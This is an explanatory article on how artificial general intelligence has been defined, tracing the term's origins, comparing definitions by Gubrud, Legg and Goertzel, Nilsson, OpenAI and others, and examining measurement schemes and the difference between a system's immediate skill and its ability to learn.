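# Defining artificial general intelligence as the ability to do any task a human can, and whether connecting senses and motor outputs to a neural network is enough

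## What people have meant by artificial general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence whose abilities are about as broad as a human's. People use the term to distinguish such systems from "narrow" programs, such as one that beats every human at chess but can do nothing else. Researchers, companies and journalists have defined AGI in many ways. The simplest definition is a system that can do any task a human can.

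Defining AGI as the ability to do any task a human can leaves open what counts as a task. People write letters and solve equations, but they also carry furniture, cut hair and change bandages. A machine that could do all the desk work but none of the physical work would meet some definitions of AGI and not others.

The definition also leaves open what counts as being able to do a task. An adult who has never driven cannot drive today, but most people would say the adult is able to drive in the sense that some months of lessons would be enough. *Immediate skill* is what a system can do now, with no further training, and *learning ability* is what it could come to do given a stated amount of practice, data and help. A newborn child has almost no immediate skill but a great deal of learning ability, while a pocket calculator has some immediate skill and cannot learn.

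The philosopher Nick Bostrom says in TRT World's *What's AGI, the AI frontier that promises super-intelligence in machines?* that differences between definitions of AGI mattered little while it was far off, but matter more as it gets closer. In September 2026, Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, both said that AGI had arrived. According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither specified a definition or a test.

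### Neural networks, agents and policies

Most of the systems in this debate are neural networks, programs that turn one list of numbers into another through a very large number of simple arithmetic steps. A network's weights are the adjustable numbers that determine its output for any given input. To train a network, engineers usually start with random weights, feed it examples, and let an automatic procedure shift each weight slightly in the direction that improves the output. A large language model, like the one behind ChatGPT, is a neural network trained mainly by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text.

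An agent is anything that takes in observations and chooses actions. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action, given everything it has observed and done so far. In a neural agent, a neural network receives the observations and produces the actions, and the network's weights determine the policy.

The two senses of "able" can be defined fairly precisely for a neural agent. Its immediate skill is what it does with its current weights, and its learning ability is what it does after more experience. Further training on that experience can change the weights, or the agent can use its earlier observations as a guide while the weights stay the same.

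In a third and much weaker sense, a network is general if, for every human task, some setting of its weights would perform it. Cameras can supply a network's inputs and its outputs can drive motors, which suggests that such settings may exist. But someone would still have to find them, and their existence would not show that any existing network has these skills or could acquire them.

### Where the term came from

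The goal of artificial general intelligence is older than the term. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, predicted machines that would "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight", and at least two of those activities require a body. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* quotes his list.

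The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), where Mark Gubrud considered how the military balance would change if machines could design, build and run weapons without people. Gubrud used the phrase for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", "can acquire, manipulate and reason with general knowledge", and are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" for which "a human intelligence would otherwise be needed".

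The first clause sets a requirement for the system's internal machinery, which most later definitions dropped. Gubrud partly dropped it too, adding that such systems need not copy the brain or be conscious. His test was whether they could replace human brains in jobs such as running a mine or a factory, piloting an airplane, analyzing intelligence data or planning a battle. The definition concerns replacing only the brain, because the mine's equipment and the airplane do the physical work.

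Hardly anyone in AI noticed, and the term arose again a few years later. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Ben Goertzel recalls editing a book with Cassio Pennachin in "2002 or so" on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Its working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. He emailed friends to ask for a better one, and Shane Legg, a former employee of his who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". The editors had also considered "strong AI" but rejected it because its opposite, "weak AI", insulted other people's work, and because philosophers already used "strong AI" for a claim about whether a machine can really have a mind. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

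Accounts differ slightly. Peter Voss, another AI researcher, told Intel in an interview that he, Goertzel and Legg settled on the title together. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), including Legg, date the term's spread among computer scientists to 2001 in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*.

After IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, some researchers felt that their colleagues were building machines for single tasks and had lost sight of the field's original goal. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that the new term "artificial general intelligence" was an attempt to return to that goal. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, remembers the term as "a pejorative" that divided researchers into those doing meaningful work and those wasting their time on games. She notes that the supposedly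 narrow work later helped the field advance.

Goertzel never thought "artificial general intelligence" was a good description. Goertzel concedes that no real system will ever be totally general, although some can be more general than others. The psychologist Alison Gopnik goes further and denies that general intelligence exists at all, in machines or in people. She argues that different problems require different abilities, which sometimes conflict. Young children, for example, learn quickly but plan badly.

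### The main definitions

Gubrud's wording did not catch on, but Legg and Goertzel's did. According to Morris and colleagues, they described AGI as a machine able to do "the cognitive tasks that people can typically do". "Cognitive" here means non-physical, so the machine needs no robot body. Morris and colleagues object that this definition leaves open "what tasks?" and "which people?". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has similarly said that an AGI "should be able to do pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". The difference in wording could matter a lot, because what "people can typically do" suggests an ordinary person, whereas what "humans can do" may include feats that only a few specialists manage.

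Neither formula mentions learning, although the source of the first one does. In their book, as quoted by TRT World, Goertzel and Pennachin wanted systems that could solve many kinds of problems and also "learn to solve new problems" that were unknown to them when they were built. Murray Shanahan made learning central in *The Technological Singularity* (2015), defining AGI as AI "that is not specialized to carry out specific tasks" and that "can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human". Under that definition, a system that started with no useful skills could qualify, as long as people could teach it.

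A different tradition starts from paid work. In 2005 Nils Nilsson, another of the field's founders, proposed replacing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, with an "employment test". *What is AGI?*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the original condition: "AI programs must be able to perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans." Nilsson then relaxed this to showing that "we have the capability to automate them", whether or not anyone does. One reason was that many jobs will disappear anyway, as making buggy whips did.

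Ten thousand separate programs, one for each occupation, could together pass the relaxed test without any of them being general. MIRI's essay describes a cruder bundle of this kind, a "Kludge AI" assembled from the best narrow programs, and says it would not have general intelligence because it might be unable to handle an unfamiliar problem or apply what it had learned in one field to another. The essay nevertheless favors Nilsson's test. These positions are consistent only if one system has to do all the jobs, which Nilsson's wording does not require.

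OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is stricter than defining AGI as the ability to do any task a human can, because the systems must outperform people rather than match them, but it is also looser, because it covers only most economically valuable work. Morris and colleagues doubt that economic value captures everything people mean by intelligence, and give artistic creativity and emotional intelligence as examples of what it may miss.

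Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, argue that the term has no precise meaning and that its definitions mostly serve the financial interests of the organizations offering them. Fortune (2026) reports that some computer scientists avoid the term because they consider it permanently undefined and unmeasurable. The charge of self-interest has some force against companies that raise money on the promise of AGI, but less against the wording itself, because Nilsson had proposed much the same standard thirteen years before the charter. In April, Altman (2026) set out OpenAI's aims anew in *Our principles*, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes as putting less weight on AGI than the charter did.

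The most recent proposal is to drop the term. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, want the field to aim instead for a system "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do". It should also be able to adapt to useful tasks that no human can do. They object to the word "general" because humans are not general either. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player in history, looks brilliant only in comparison with other people, and plays badly by the standard of a modern chess program.

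Hassabis has replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that no brain ever has enough of these, and that under real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They seem to be right about the fraction, but the plain definition doesn't depend on it, because "any task a human can" covers only the tasks humans can do, however small a share of all possible tasks they are.

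### Doing, learning and the range of tasks

Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions along two axes. The first separates AI that can *do* tasks out of the box from AI that can *learn* to do them. The second is the scope of the tasks, which can be anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. Definitions with the widest scope include the one Legg and Marcus Hutter gave in 2007, which measures an agent's ability to achieve goals across all computable environments. The seven definitions above are all narrower. The table classifies them by their wording and shows whether they include physical work.

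| Definition | Do or learn | Scope of tasks | Physical work included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gubrud, 1997 | Mainly do | Human tasks that matter to industry and war | Yes, through machines such as aircraft |
| Legg and Goertzel, early 2000s | Do | Cognitive tasks people can typically do | No |
| Nilsson, 2005 | Do | Jobs people are paid for | Yes, since many jobs are manual |
| Shanahan, 2015 | Learn | As broad a range as a human's | Not excluded |
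| OpenAI, 2018 | Do | Most economically valuable work | Unclear |
| Hassabis, quoted in 2024 | Do | Nearly any cognitive task humans can do | No |
| Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026 | Learn | Anything humans can do, plus useful tasks beyond that | Yes |

Gubrud's definition is hard to place on the first axis. A system that can "acquire" general knowledge is learning, but Gubrud cared about whether it could take over the job. Nilsson's relaxed version is also hard to place, because it attributes the ability to the people who might build the machine instead of the machine itself.

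Goldfeder and colleagues prefer to define artificial general intelligence by learning, partly because they think learning is easier to measure than performance. Checking that a system can do everything would take an endless and growing list of tests, whereas learning can be measured by how fast the system picks up new tasks. François Chollet had earlier proposed a related measure, how efficiently a system gains skill from experience. Learning is easier to measure, but by less than Goldfeder and colleagues suggest. Somebody still has to choose the new tasks, and they admit that they have not defined which tasks outside the human range are useful enough to count. Others still define general intelligence by performance and have tried to make it measurable, among them Morris and colleagues with a scale of levels and Dan Hendrycks and colleagues with a set of cognitive tests.

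Neither axis measures how *well* a system must perform. Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026) reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google considers this a separate dimension. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig concluded in 2023 that AGI already existed. Anyone who thinks AGI requires a certain level of skill will disagree. Morris and colleagues do, arguing that a system that writes code or does mathematics unreliably does not yet perform well enough for its breadth to count.

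Minsky's machine was supposed to be able to grease a car. According to Mitchell, later definitions dropped physical work once it became obvious that robots would go on struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. If she is right, researchers excluded physical work because it was hard for machines, which is a poor reason to think it takes no intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues criticize Hassabis's wording because it seems to exclude even walking.

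OpenAI's charter is the hardest definition to interpret. It refers to economically valuable work, which plainly includes plumbing and nursing, but Morris and colleagues suspect that OpenAI did not mean to include robotics, because the company closed its robotics research division in 2021. The closure is weak evidence of what OpenAI meant when it published the charter three years earlier, and the wider reading fits the wording better.

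Even Goertzel, whose name is on the best-known version of the cognitive definition, did not hold to it strictly. He and colleagues also proposed the "coffee test", which MIRI lists among its candidate tests for AGI. To pass, a machine must "go into an average American house and figure out how to make coffee", which means finding the coffee machine, working out the buttons and locating the coffee in the cupboard.

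## Which tasks and which humans set the standard

Suppose there are only 100 tasks in the world and three people. All three can do the same 10 tasks, and each can do another 30 that the others can't. An AI that can do "any task a human can" might then have to do the 10 tasks that everyone can do, the 40 that one particular person can do, or all 100.

The machine must do 10 tasks if "any task a human can" covers only what everybody can do, 40 if it has to match one person, and 100 if it has to do whatever at least one person can do. Nobody in the example can do all 100. The 40-task standard is also ambiguous, because a machine could do 40 tasks without doing the same 40 as any person. It might even fail at all ten tasks that everyone can do.

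As more people are counted, the set of tasks that everyone can do never grows and the set that at least one person can do never shrinks, while the set that a typical individual can do stays about the same. Among eight billion people, the first set is nearly empty, since some people cannot see, read or speak, and the second includes brain surgery and writing Finnish poetry. A usable definition therefore has to specify a *reference human*, the person or group whose abilities set the standard.

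*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) argues that "human-level" has no fixed meaning until someone makes this choice and several others. In the paper's formal version, anyone who claims a system is general must specify a family of tasks, a weight for each task, a measure of performance, and a budget of computation, memory, time and practice. The system's generality is its weighted average performance within that budget. A machine that does 40 of the hundred tasks perfectly and fails the rest scores 0.4 if all tasks weigh the same. It scores 0.9 if each task is weighted by its share of the work people want done and those 40 make up nine tenths of that work.

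Majumdar also argues, correctly, that a very small change in the weights can cost a system its AGI status, but this only affects systems that barely passed. Moving 1% of the weight from tasks a system can do to tasks it cannot lowers its average by at most one percentage point. The average could fall much further if nearly every task changed slightly, for example through rewording, and the system could not handle the new wording.

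### Percentiles of skilled adults

Morris and colleagues objected that the cognitive definition leaves open "which people?" and proposed a scale instead. They first compared nine existing definitions and drew six principles from them. One is that a definition should concern capabilities, not the processes behind them. Another is that it should cover both generality (the range of tasks) and performance (how well the system does each one). A third is that it should require "metacognitive" tasks, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask a person for help, but not physical ones.

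The other three principles concern testing. A system qualifies once it has shown that it could do the work, even if no company deploys it, because laws or ethical worries might prevent deployment. The test tasks should resemble things people value in real life, even if a computer cannot score them. Finally, a definition should set out several levels of progress rather than a single endpoint, as engineers do for self-driving cars.

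The scale has six levels, and Morris and colleagues gave examples of each as of 2023.

| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
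| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

Morris and colleagues place several older definitions on this scale, with Shanahan's and Legg's at Competent and OpenAI's at Exceptional. The claim by Agüera y Arcas and Norvig that AGI existed in 2023 fits at Emerging.

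From level 2 to level 4, the reference human changes with the task. Testers would compare a system's English writing only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English, and presumably its accounting only with that of people who can do accounts. Level 2, Competent AGI, requires a system to reach the 50th percentile on most cognitive tasks. In the example with 100 tasks, that means at least 51 tasks, and none of the three people can do more than 40. A real person who equaled the median translator, accountant and programmer would already be very unusual, so even level 2 is probably beyond any individual.

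Morris and colleagues do not settle how broad a system must be. Their scale requires a given level of performance on "most" tasks, which could mean 51% of them or 95%. They expect the necessary share to be very high, though probably below 100%, since individual people's abilities are uneven too. But they also write that a critic can show that a system is not an AGI at some level by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot, which taken literally allows no gaps. They offer no list of tasks because they think nobody could write a complete one and testers should keep adding to any list.

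Google DeepMind has since proposed a different comparison group, a large sample of adults that reflects the population except that everyone in it has finished high school or the equivalent. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), whose coauthors include Morris and Legg, proposes giving the system and the sample the same tasks, under the same conditions and with the same tools. The tasks would test ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation of outputs such as speech or movement, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and the "executive functions" that keep behavior directed at a goal. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. The result would be a profile showing what percentage of the sample the system beats on each faculty.

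Burnell and colleagues have published a method but no scores for real systems. They suggest that a system above the median on all ten faculties would match the abilities of at least half the sample. This doesn't follow, because the system could beat a different half of the sample on each faculty. Most adults would also not meet this standard. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so the real share is larger, but it must still be less than half.

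### Ten domains and a well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well ...". It explicitly sets the standard at one such adult rather than the combined knowledge and skill of all educated adults, which would be superhuman.

The list of abilities comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities. Psychologists developed it over about a century by giving people many different tests and working out which scores rise and fall together. Hendrycks and colleagues took ten broad domains from the theory, gave each one 10% of the total score, and divided each into narrower abilities with their own points. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, covers deduction (2%), induction (4%), understanding what other people believe (2%), planning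 (1%) and adapting to unstated rules (1%). In one question about beliefs, Mary is carrying a can of Pringles to the cashier, and the system must say whether she is likely to know that the chips inside are moldy. The definition describes tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, so anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time.

| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
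|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | From recognizing letters to composing text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Problems that habit cannot solve | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information | 0% | 0% |
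| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts without inventing them | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Understanding and making images and video | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

*AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) attributes most of GPT-5's gain to improvements in handling images, sound and mathematics, and to its ability to take in much more text at once. Khoja, who helped design the battery, gave a 50% chance that a public model would score above 95% by the end of 2028.

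Nobody seems to have published a total score on this battery for any 2026 model. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Results on other tests are hard to convert into scores on this one. According to the AGI Society, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. That result could not raise its total above GPT-5's, because the battery gives no credit for ability beyond an educated adult's level and GPT-5 already had all ten points for mathematics.

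It is also uncertain whether the educated adult would score 100%. One of the sample questions requires finding the value of *k* for which the integral of *kxe*^(−2*x*) from zero to infinity equals 1. Many people with good degrees in law or history could not do that. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a full score represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered every domain, not just someone who went to college. Burnell and colleagues criticize existing efforts, including this one, for lacking robust comparisons with human performance. Without such comparisons, nobody can say how far a score of 57% is below a real person's.

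A low score in one domain may also come from a weakness in another. Khoja and Hiscott describe models that did worse than most people on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a visual puzzle test of reasoning. Given written descriptions of the same puzzles, the top models gained 15 to 40 points and beat most people, showing that they could reason well enough but had trouble seeing the puzzles.

Another problem is that adding up domain scores can hide a complete failure in one domain. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a system could score 90% with a zero in one domain, and they advise reporting the score for every domain. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tries to make the overall score reflect such gaps. For ten domain scores *s*₁ to *s*₁₀, the generalized mean is ((*s*₁^*p* + … + *s*₁₀^*p*) / 10)^(1/*p*). With *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average, and the lower *p*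 is, the more the weakest domains pull the result down. Fourati averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1. This lowers GPT-5's score from 58% in Fourati's version of the ordinary average to 24%, and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%.

The 24% depends partly on how zero scores are handled. At *p* = 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, which is zero whenever any score is zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing each zero with a tiny positive number, which gives GPT-5 16% at that point. Making that number a hundred times larger would raise the 16% to about 25%. The choice of average hardly matters for the plain definition, though, because a system that scores zero in a domain where people can do the tasks fails to meet it, whatever its overall score.

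A more basic doubt is whether a classification of human abilities suits machines. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) cites Krakauer's analysis of AI models' scores on four benchmarks. In 2023 and 2024, a single underlying factor accounted for 92% of the variation in scores. After the arrival of models that reason at length before answering, it accounted for 64%, so a good score on one test had become a weaker sign of good scores on the others. Hendrycks and colleagues partly avoid this problem by testing each domain separately. But they still use a handful of tasks to represent a broad ability within each domain, and the evidence that those tasks represent it comes from human test results.

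The battery has one clear advantage over the DeepMind scale. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that Hendrycks and colleagues fixed their domains in advance, so nobody can declare a system general by counting only the subjects it is good at. The same paper criticizes them for not saying whether performing when prompted is enough.

### Whether most people should pass

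The forum post *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* criticizes definitions under which AGI must be able to do anything a human can do on a computer. Because some humans are as capable as Einstein, these definitions require genius, even though their wording suggests ordinary ability. The post argues that this misleads the public, who hear that AI is far from "human level" when it is only far from a standard that almost no human meets.

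The author would use "strong AGI" only for a system that can do everything the average person can do on a computer, and "weak AGI" for one that reasons at a human level but may lack something such as long-term memory. A system that matched the smartest humans at everything would count as superintelligence.

A commenter replied that a definition is bad if it *includes* most humans, because the interesting things humanity does are the work of people with abilities that most others lack. The commenter argued that people have read warnings for years about AGI with those rare abilities, so calling something weaker "AGI" will confuse them. The author answered that the best-known warnings, including Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, were about superintelligence, not AGI.

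The author has the better argument about what the word means. People are the standard example of general intelligence, so a test that nearly all of them fail must be measuring something else as well. The commenter's point about consequences may be true, but it doesn't support the 100-task reading either. A machine that equaled the best chemists and programmers could change the world even if it couldn't follow the plot of a children's film, yet it would not meet any of the three readings of "any task a human can". Anyone worried about AI's effects on the world can track a short list of important tasks without considering generality.

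Another commenter suggested an intermediate standard, under which a machine must do every computer task as well as a median human who has had a month of training. Most people in the world do not know the rules of chess, but most could learn to play passably in a month, while few could learn to prove new theorems. The standard therefore includes many tasks that not everyone can already do, but excludes those that only specialists can do. It also avoids failing a machine for not knowing a company's private procedures, which no new employee knows either.

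### Whether humans are general

All of these proposals measure generality against some human. LeCun, who co-wrote the proposal to drop the term AGI, thinks this is a mistake. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that he made the remark on a podcast and that Hassabis replied on X that LeCun is "just plain incorrect". Elon Musk added "Demis is right", according to Benzinga's *Elon Musk Backs Demis Hassabis In Dispute With Meta's Yann LeCun*.

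Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, distinguish two claims that people often confuse. The first is that an average educated person can do a very wide range of things. They respond that this person can't play chess like a grandmaster or compose like Beethoven. The second is that a human can specialize in anything, given the training. Their counterexample is chess, where programs that are not especially hard to write can beat Magnus Carlsen.

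Goldfeder and colleagues use evolution to explain why people overestimate the range of their own abilities. Our ancestors' survival depended on walking and seeing but not on chess, so walking and seeing feel easy to us and chess feels hard. For computers, the reverse has tended to be true, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that people misjudge their range because they cannot perceive what they are missing. For example, some animals find their way by echo, which humans do poorly.

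They also rely on David Wolpert and William Macready's 1997 "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no method does better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. For example, suppose a program sees the first two symbols of a three-symbol sequence of 0s and 1s and guesses the third. There are eight such sequences, and any rule guesses right on exactly four. A program can do better only if some sequences are more common than others and its rule suits the common ones.

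Goldfeder and colleagues restate the theorem in terms of energy. A system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none left for each, so it will perform worse than a system that concentrates on a few. This assumes that the tasks have nothing in common. Where learning one task helps with another, a system does not have to learn each one separately, and Goldfeder and colleagues rely on this when they recommend that AI systems learn a general model of the world. The theorem rules out a machine that is good at everything, but it has little bearing on the tasks people do, which have many regularities that a single system could exploit.

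Hassabis and Musk reply that a brain could in principle learn anything computable. This uses "general" in a different sense, the one that applies to a Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. A person with a pencil and unlimited paper could work through a chess program's instructions by hand and play better than Carlsen, though each move might take several thousand years. But an ordinary laptop with unlimited memory is also general in this sense. If that were enough, AGI would have arrived decades ago, so their premise cannot show that humans are general in a sense that helps define AGI.

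The numbers support what Goldfeder and colleagues said about the limits of real brains. There are 2^1024 ways to assign a yes or no to every combination of ten yes-or-no inputs, a number with 309 digits, and no brain could store more than a tiny fraction of them. But almost all of those assignments are patternless lists that nobody would want to learn, so being unable to memorize them is a strange reason to call someone specialized.

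The remaining dispute is largely about a word. Crypto India Magazine's *Demis Hassabis and Yann LeCun Clash* quotes LeCun's clarification, "I object to the use of 'general' to mean 'human level'". Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate the objection that this is only semantics. They reply that the name of a field's goal matters because people who think humans are general may aim only to copy them. That is a fair reason to choose another name or a more ambitious goal, but it does not make human-level AI any harder to build. If humans are specialists, human-level AI requires a narrower range of abilities than it seemed to.

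Their argument is stronger against the 100-task reading. They call the DeepMind definition infeasible because no system with finite resources could perform so many tasks so well. The number of human tasks is finite, so a system with limited energy could still have some for each. Yet people manage all hundred tasks only by dividing them up, with each person spending years on a few. This shows that each task is possible, but not that a single system can do them all.

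## Being able to do a task and already knowing how

In *The Paradoxes of Time Travel*, the philosopher David Lewis (1976) argued that "can" has no fixed meaning. To say that something can happen is to say that it is compatible with certain facts, and the context determines which facts count. Lewis used himself as an example. Unlike an ape, he had a larynx and nervous system suited to speaking Finnish, so his speaking it was compatible with the facts about his anatomy. But it was not compatible with a larger set of facts that included his lack of training. He had never studied the language, and he warned his readers not to take him to Helsinki as an interpreter.

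Lewis used this point to solve a puzzle about time travel. A man goes back to 1921 to shoot his grandfather, who died in bed in 1957. He has a good rifle and a clear shot, so he can do it, but his grandfather survived, so he can't. Lewis argues that each conclusion is true relative to a different set of facts, and that the mistake is to switch sets in the middle of an argument. It is easy to make the same mistake about AI. Two engineers may agree on every fact about a language model and still disagree about whether it can do a job, because one is considering what it does today and the other what it would do after a month of training.

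Garrett (2026), in *Concluding Notes on “The Paradoxes of Time Travel”*, objects that Lewis's account doesn't work as it stands. Someone could speak Finnish without ever having learned it and there would be no logical contradiction, so a lack of training doesn't rule it out. The objection seems right, but adding facts about how people acquire languages would repair the account. Those facts rule out an untrained person speaking Finnish this afternoon, but not in two years' time.

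Philosophers also distinguish general from specific abilities, though "general" here doesn't mean broad. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010), a trained tennis player at the service line with a racquet and ball has the specific ability to serve. Miles from a court and without a racquet, she has only the general ability. Both are kinds of immediate skill, because she needs no more lessons. A language model that has learned how to book flights but has no internet connection is like the player without a racquet. A model that has never booked a flight but could work out how has learning ability, like Lewis with his Finnish.

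### Why learning might matter more

People are the standard example of general intelligence, yet surgeons usually train for more than a decade before they operate unsupervised. If generality meant already having skills, a newborn child would be less general than a phone. This suggests that humans are general because they can learn skills they weren't born with.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, defines AGI by the ability to learn new skills rather than by having many already. A comment on *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* quotes him as saying that what matters is "not knowing how to do something, and then being able to figure it out". Shanahan similarly defines an AGI as a system that can learn as broad a range of tasks as a human. Nilsson also made the ability to learn his goal, despite his employment test. He argued that researchers should build "educable" systems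 that people could teach to do any job, rather than a separate program for each one.

Byrnes's standard is much higher than an ordinary person's ability to learn. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, a short FAQ, he describes future systems that could invent new science from scratch and pilot remote-controlled robots with great skill "after very little practice". If someone gave such a system some money and told it to found a company, it would do so as well as the most competent human chief executive working remotely. The forum post agrees that AGI is about figuring things out, but objects that Byrnes expects it to do so at the level of a genius. One can accept his emphasis on learning and still set the bar at a typical adult.

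A hypothetical world with 1,000 jobs shows how much the choice matters. System A does 900 of them well but can never learn another, while System B does only 100 but can learn any of the others in the time it takes to train a human. Later, 200 new jobs appear that neither system can do at first.

| What counts | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate skill | 900 of 1,000 (90%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
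| Skill after a human's training time for each job | 900 of 1,000 (90%) | 1,000 of 1,000 (100%) |
| Immediate skill when the new jobs appear | 900 of 1,200 (75%) | 100 of 1,200 (8%) |
| Skill after a human's training time, including the new jobs | 900 of 1,200 (75%) | 1,200 of 1,200 (100%) |

If AGI means being able to do *any* of the jobs, neither system qualifies by immediate skill, and only B qualifies by learning ability. If it means *most* of them, A qualifies on every line of the table, and B qualifies only when learning counts. So B is closer to AGI under the first definition, and A is closer under the second.

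B's perfect score also doesn't distinguish between being able to learn any one job and being able to learn all of them. If the average job takes two years to learn, B would need 1,800 years to learn the 900 jobs it lacks, one after another. Similarly, a person who could become a surgeon, a pilot or a violin maker rarely has time to become all three. Because B is software, 900 copies of it could each learn a different job at the same time, but it is unclear whether anyone could then combine them into one system with all the skills.

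### How much training, and by whom

A is assumed to be unable to learn, but in practice that depends on what counts as learning. If A is a neural network, its engineers could collect examples of the 100 jobs it can't do, train it on them, and release a new version that does all 1,000. With unlimited data, time and engineering, almost any large enough trainable network could learn almost any skill. A definition that only requires an AGI to be able to learn any human task therefore excludes very little.

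François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that developers can give a system skill at any task they know about in advance, either by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying unlimited training data. A program that plays superb chess after millions of practice games may be no better than before at learning anything else.

A definition needs to limit the amount of practice and data as well as the time. Another commenter on the forum post proposed a month of training, but computers can do a great deal of practice in a short time. A thousand copies of a program, each practicing for a week and sharing what they learn, would accumulate about nineteen years of experience between them.

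The definition also needs to specify who does the training. Outside help alone can't disqualify a system, because medical students have teachers and textbooks. But the students do much of the work themselves. They read, notice what they don't understand, and decide what to practice. When engineers retrain a network, the engineers choose the examples, decide how to score the answers, and judge when to stop. Gato, a DeepMind network from 2022, needed this kind of retraining to take on new tasks. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (Kriuk, 2026) describes subtler forms of the same dependence, since people still have to write a model's prompts and choose which documents to give it.

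The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded, argued in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that recent progress in AI depends heavily on this kind of outside work. Models that reason at length before answering can automate a field if their training has covered it well enough and their answers can be checked exactly. Gathering the knowledge and building the checkers costs money, so companies train models in one field at a time, starting with profitable ones such as programming. The foundation considers people's reasoning, by contrast, independent of their knowledge of a field. That seems too strong, because someone who knows no chemistry can't reason far about a chemical reaction. The more important difference is that a person can learn some chemistry without anybody first building a training program for them.

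### The case for skill now

Someone with a burst appendix needs a trained surgeon rather than a bright person who could become one. Employers with work to do this week are in a similar position. Goldfeder and colleagues define their own goal by learning, but they expect markets to neglect models that are too costly, too unreliable or "insufficiently accurate in the domains that matter". In the imaginary world of 1,000 jobs, A could affect 900 occupations as soon as companies installed it, while B would start with 100. A would therefore matter more to a forecast of unemployment over the following year.

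A system with enough immediate skills might hardly need to learn. If A could do all 1,000 jobs and the list never changed, its inability to learn wouldn't matter. Humans have to learn partly because a brain can't be born with the skills of a thousand professions. Developers can give a network many skills before anyone uses it, and then copy it as often as they like.

But the list changes, and so does the work within each job. An accountant has to learn this year's tax rules, and a new employee has to learn which customer always pays late. Earlier training cannot supply facts that did not exist yet or that only people in one office know. A system that could not learn such facts would be unable to do part of nearly every job, so A could do 900 jobs only if those jobs required very little learning.

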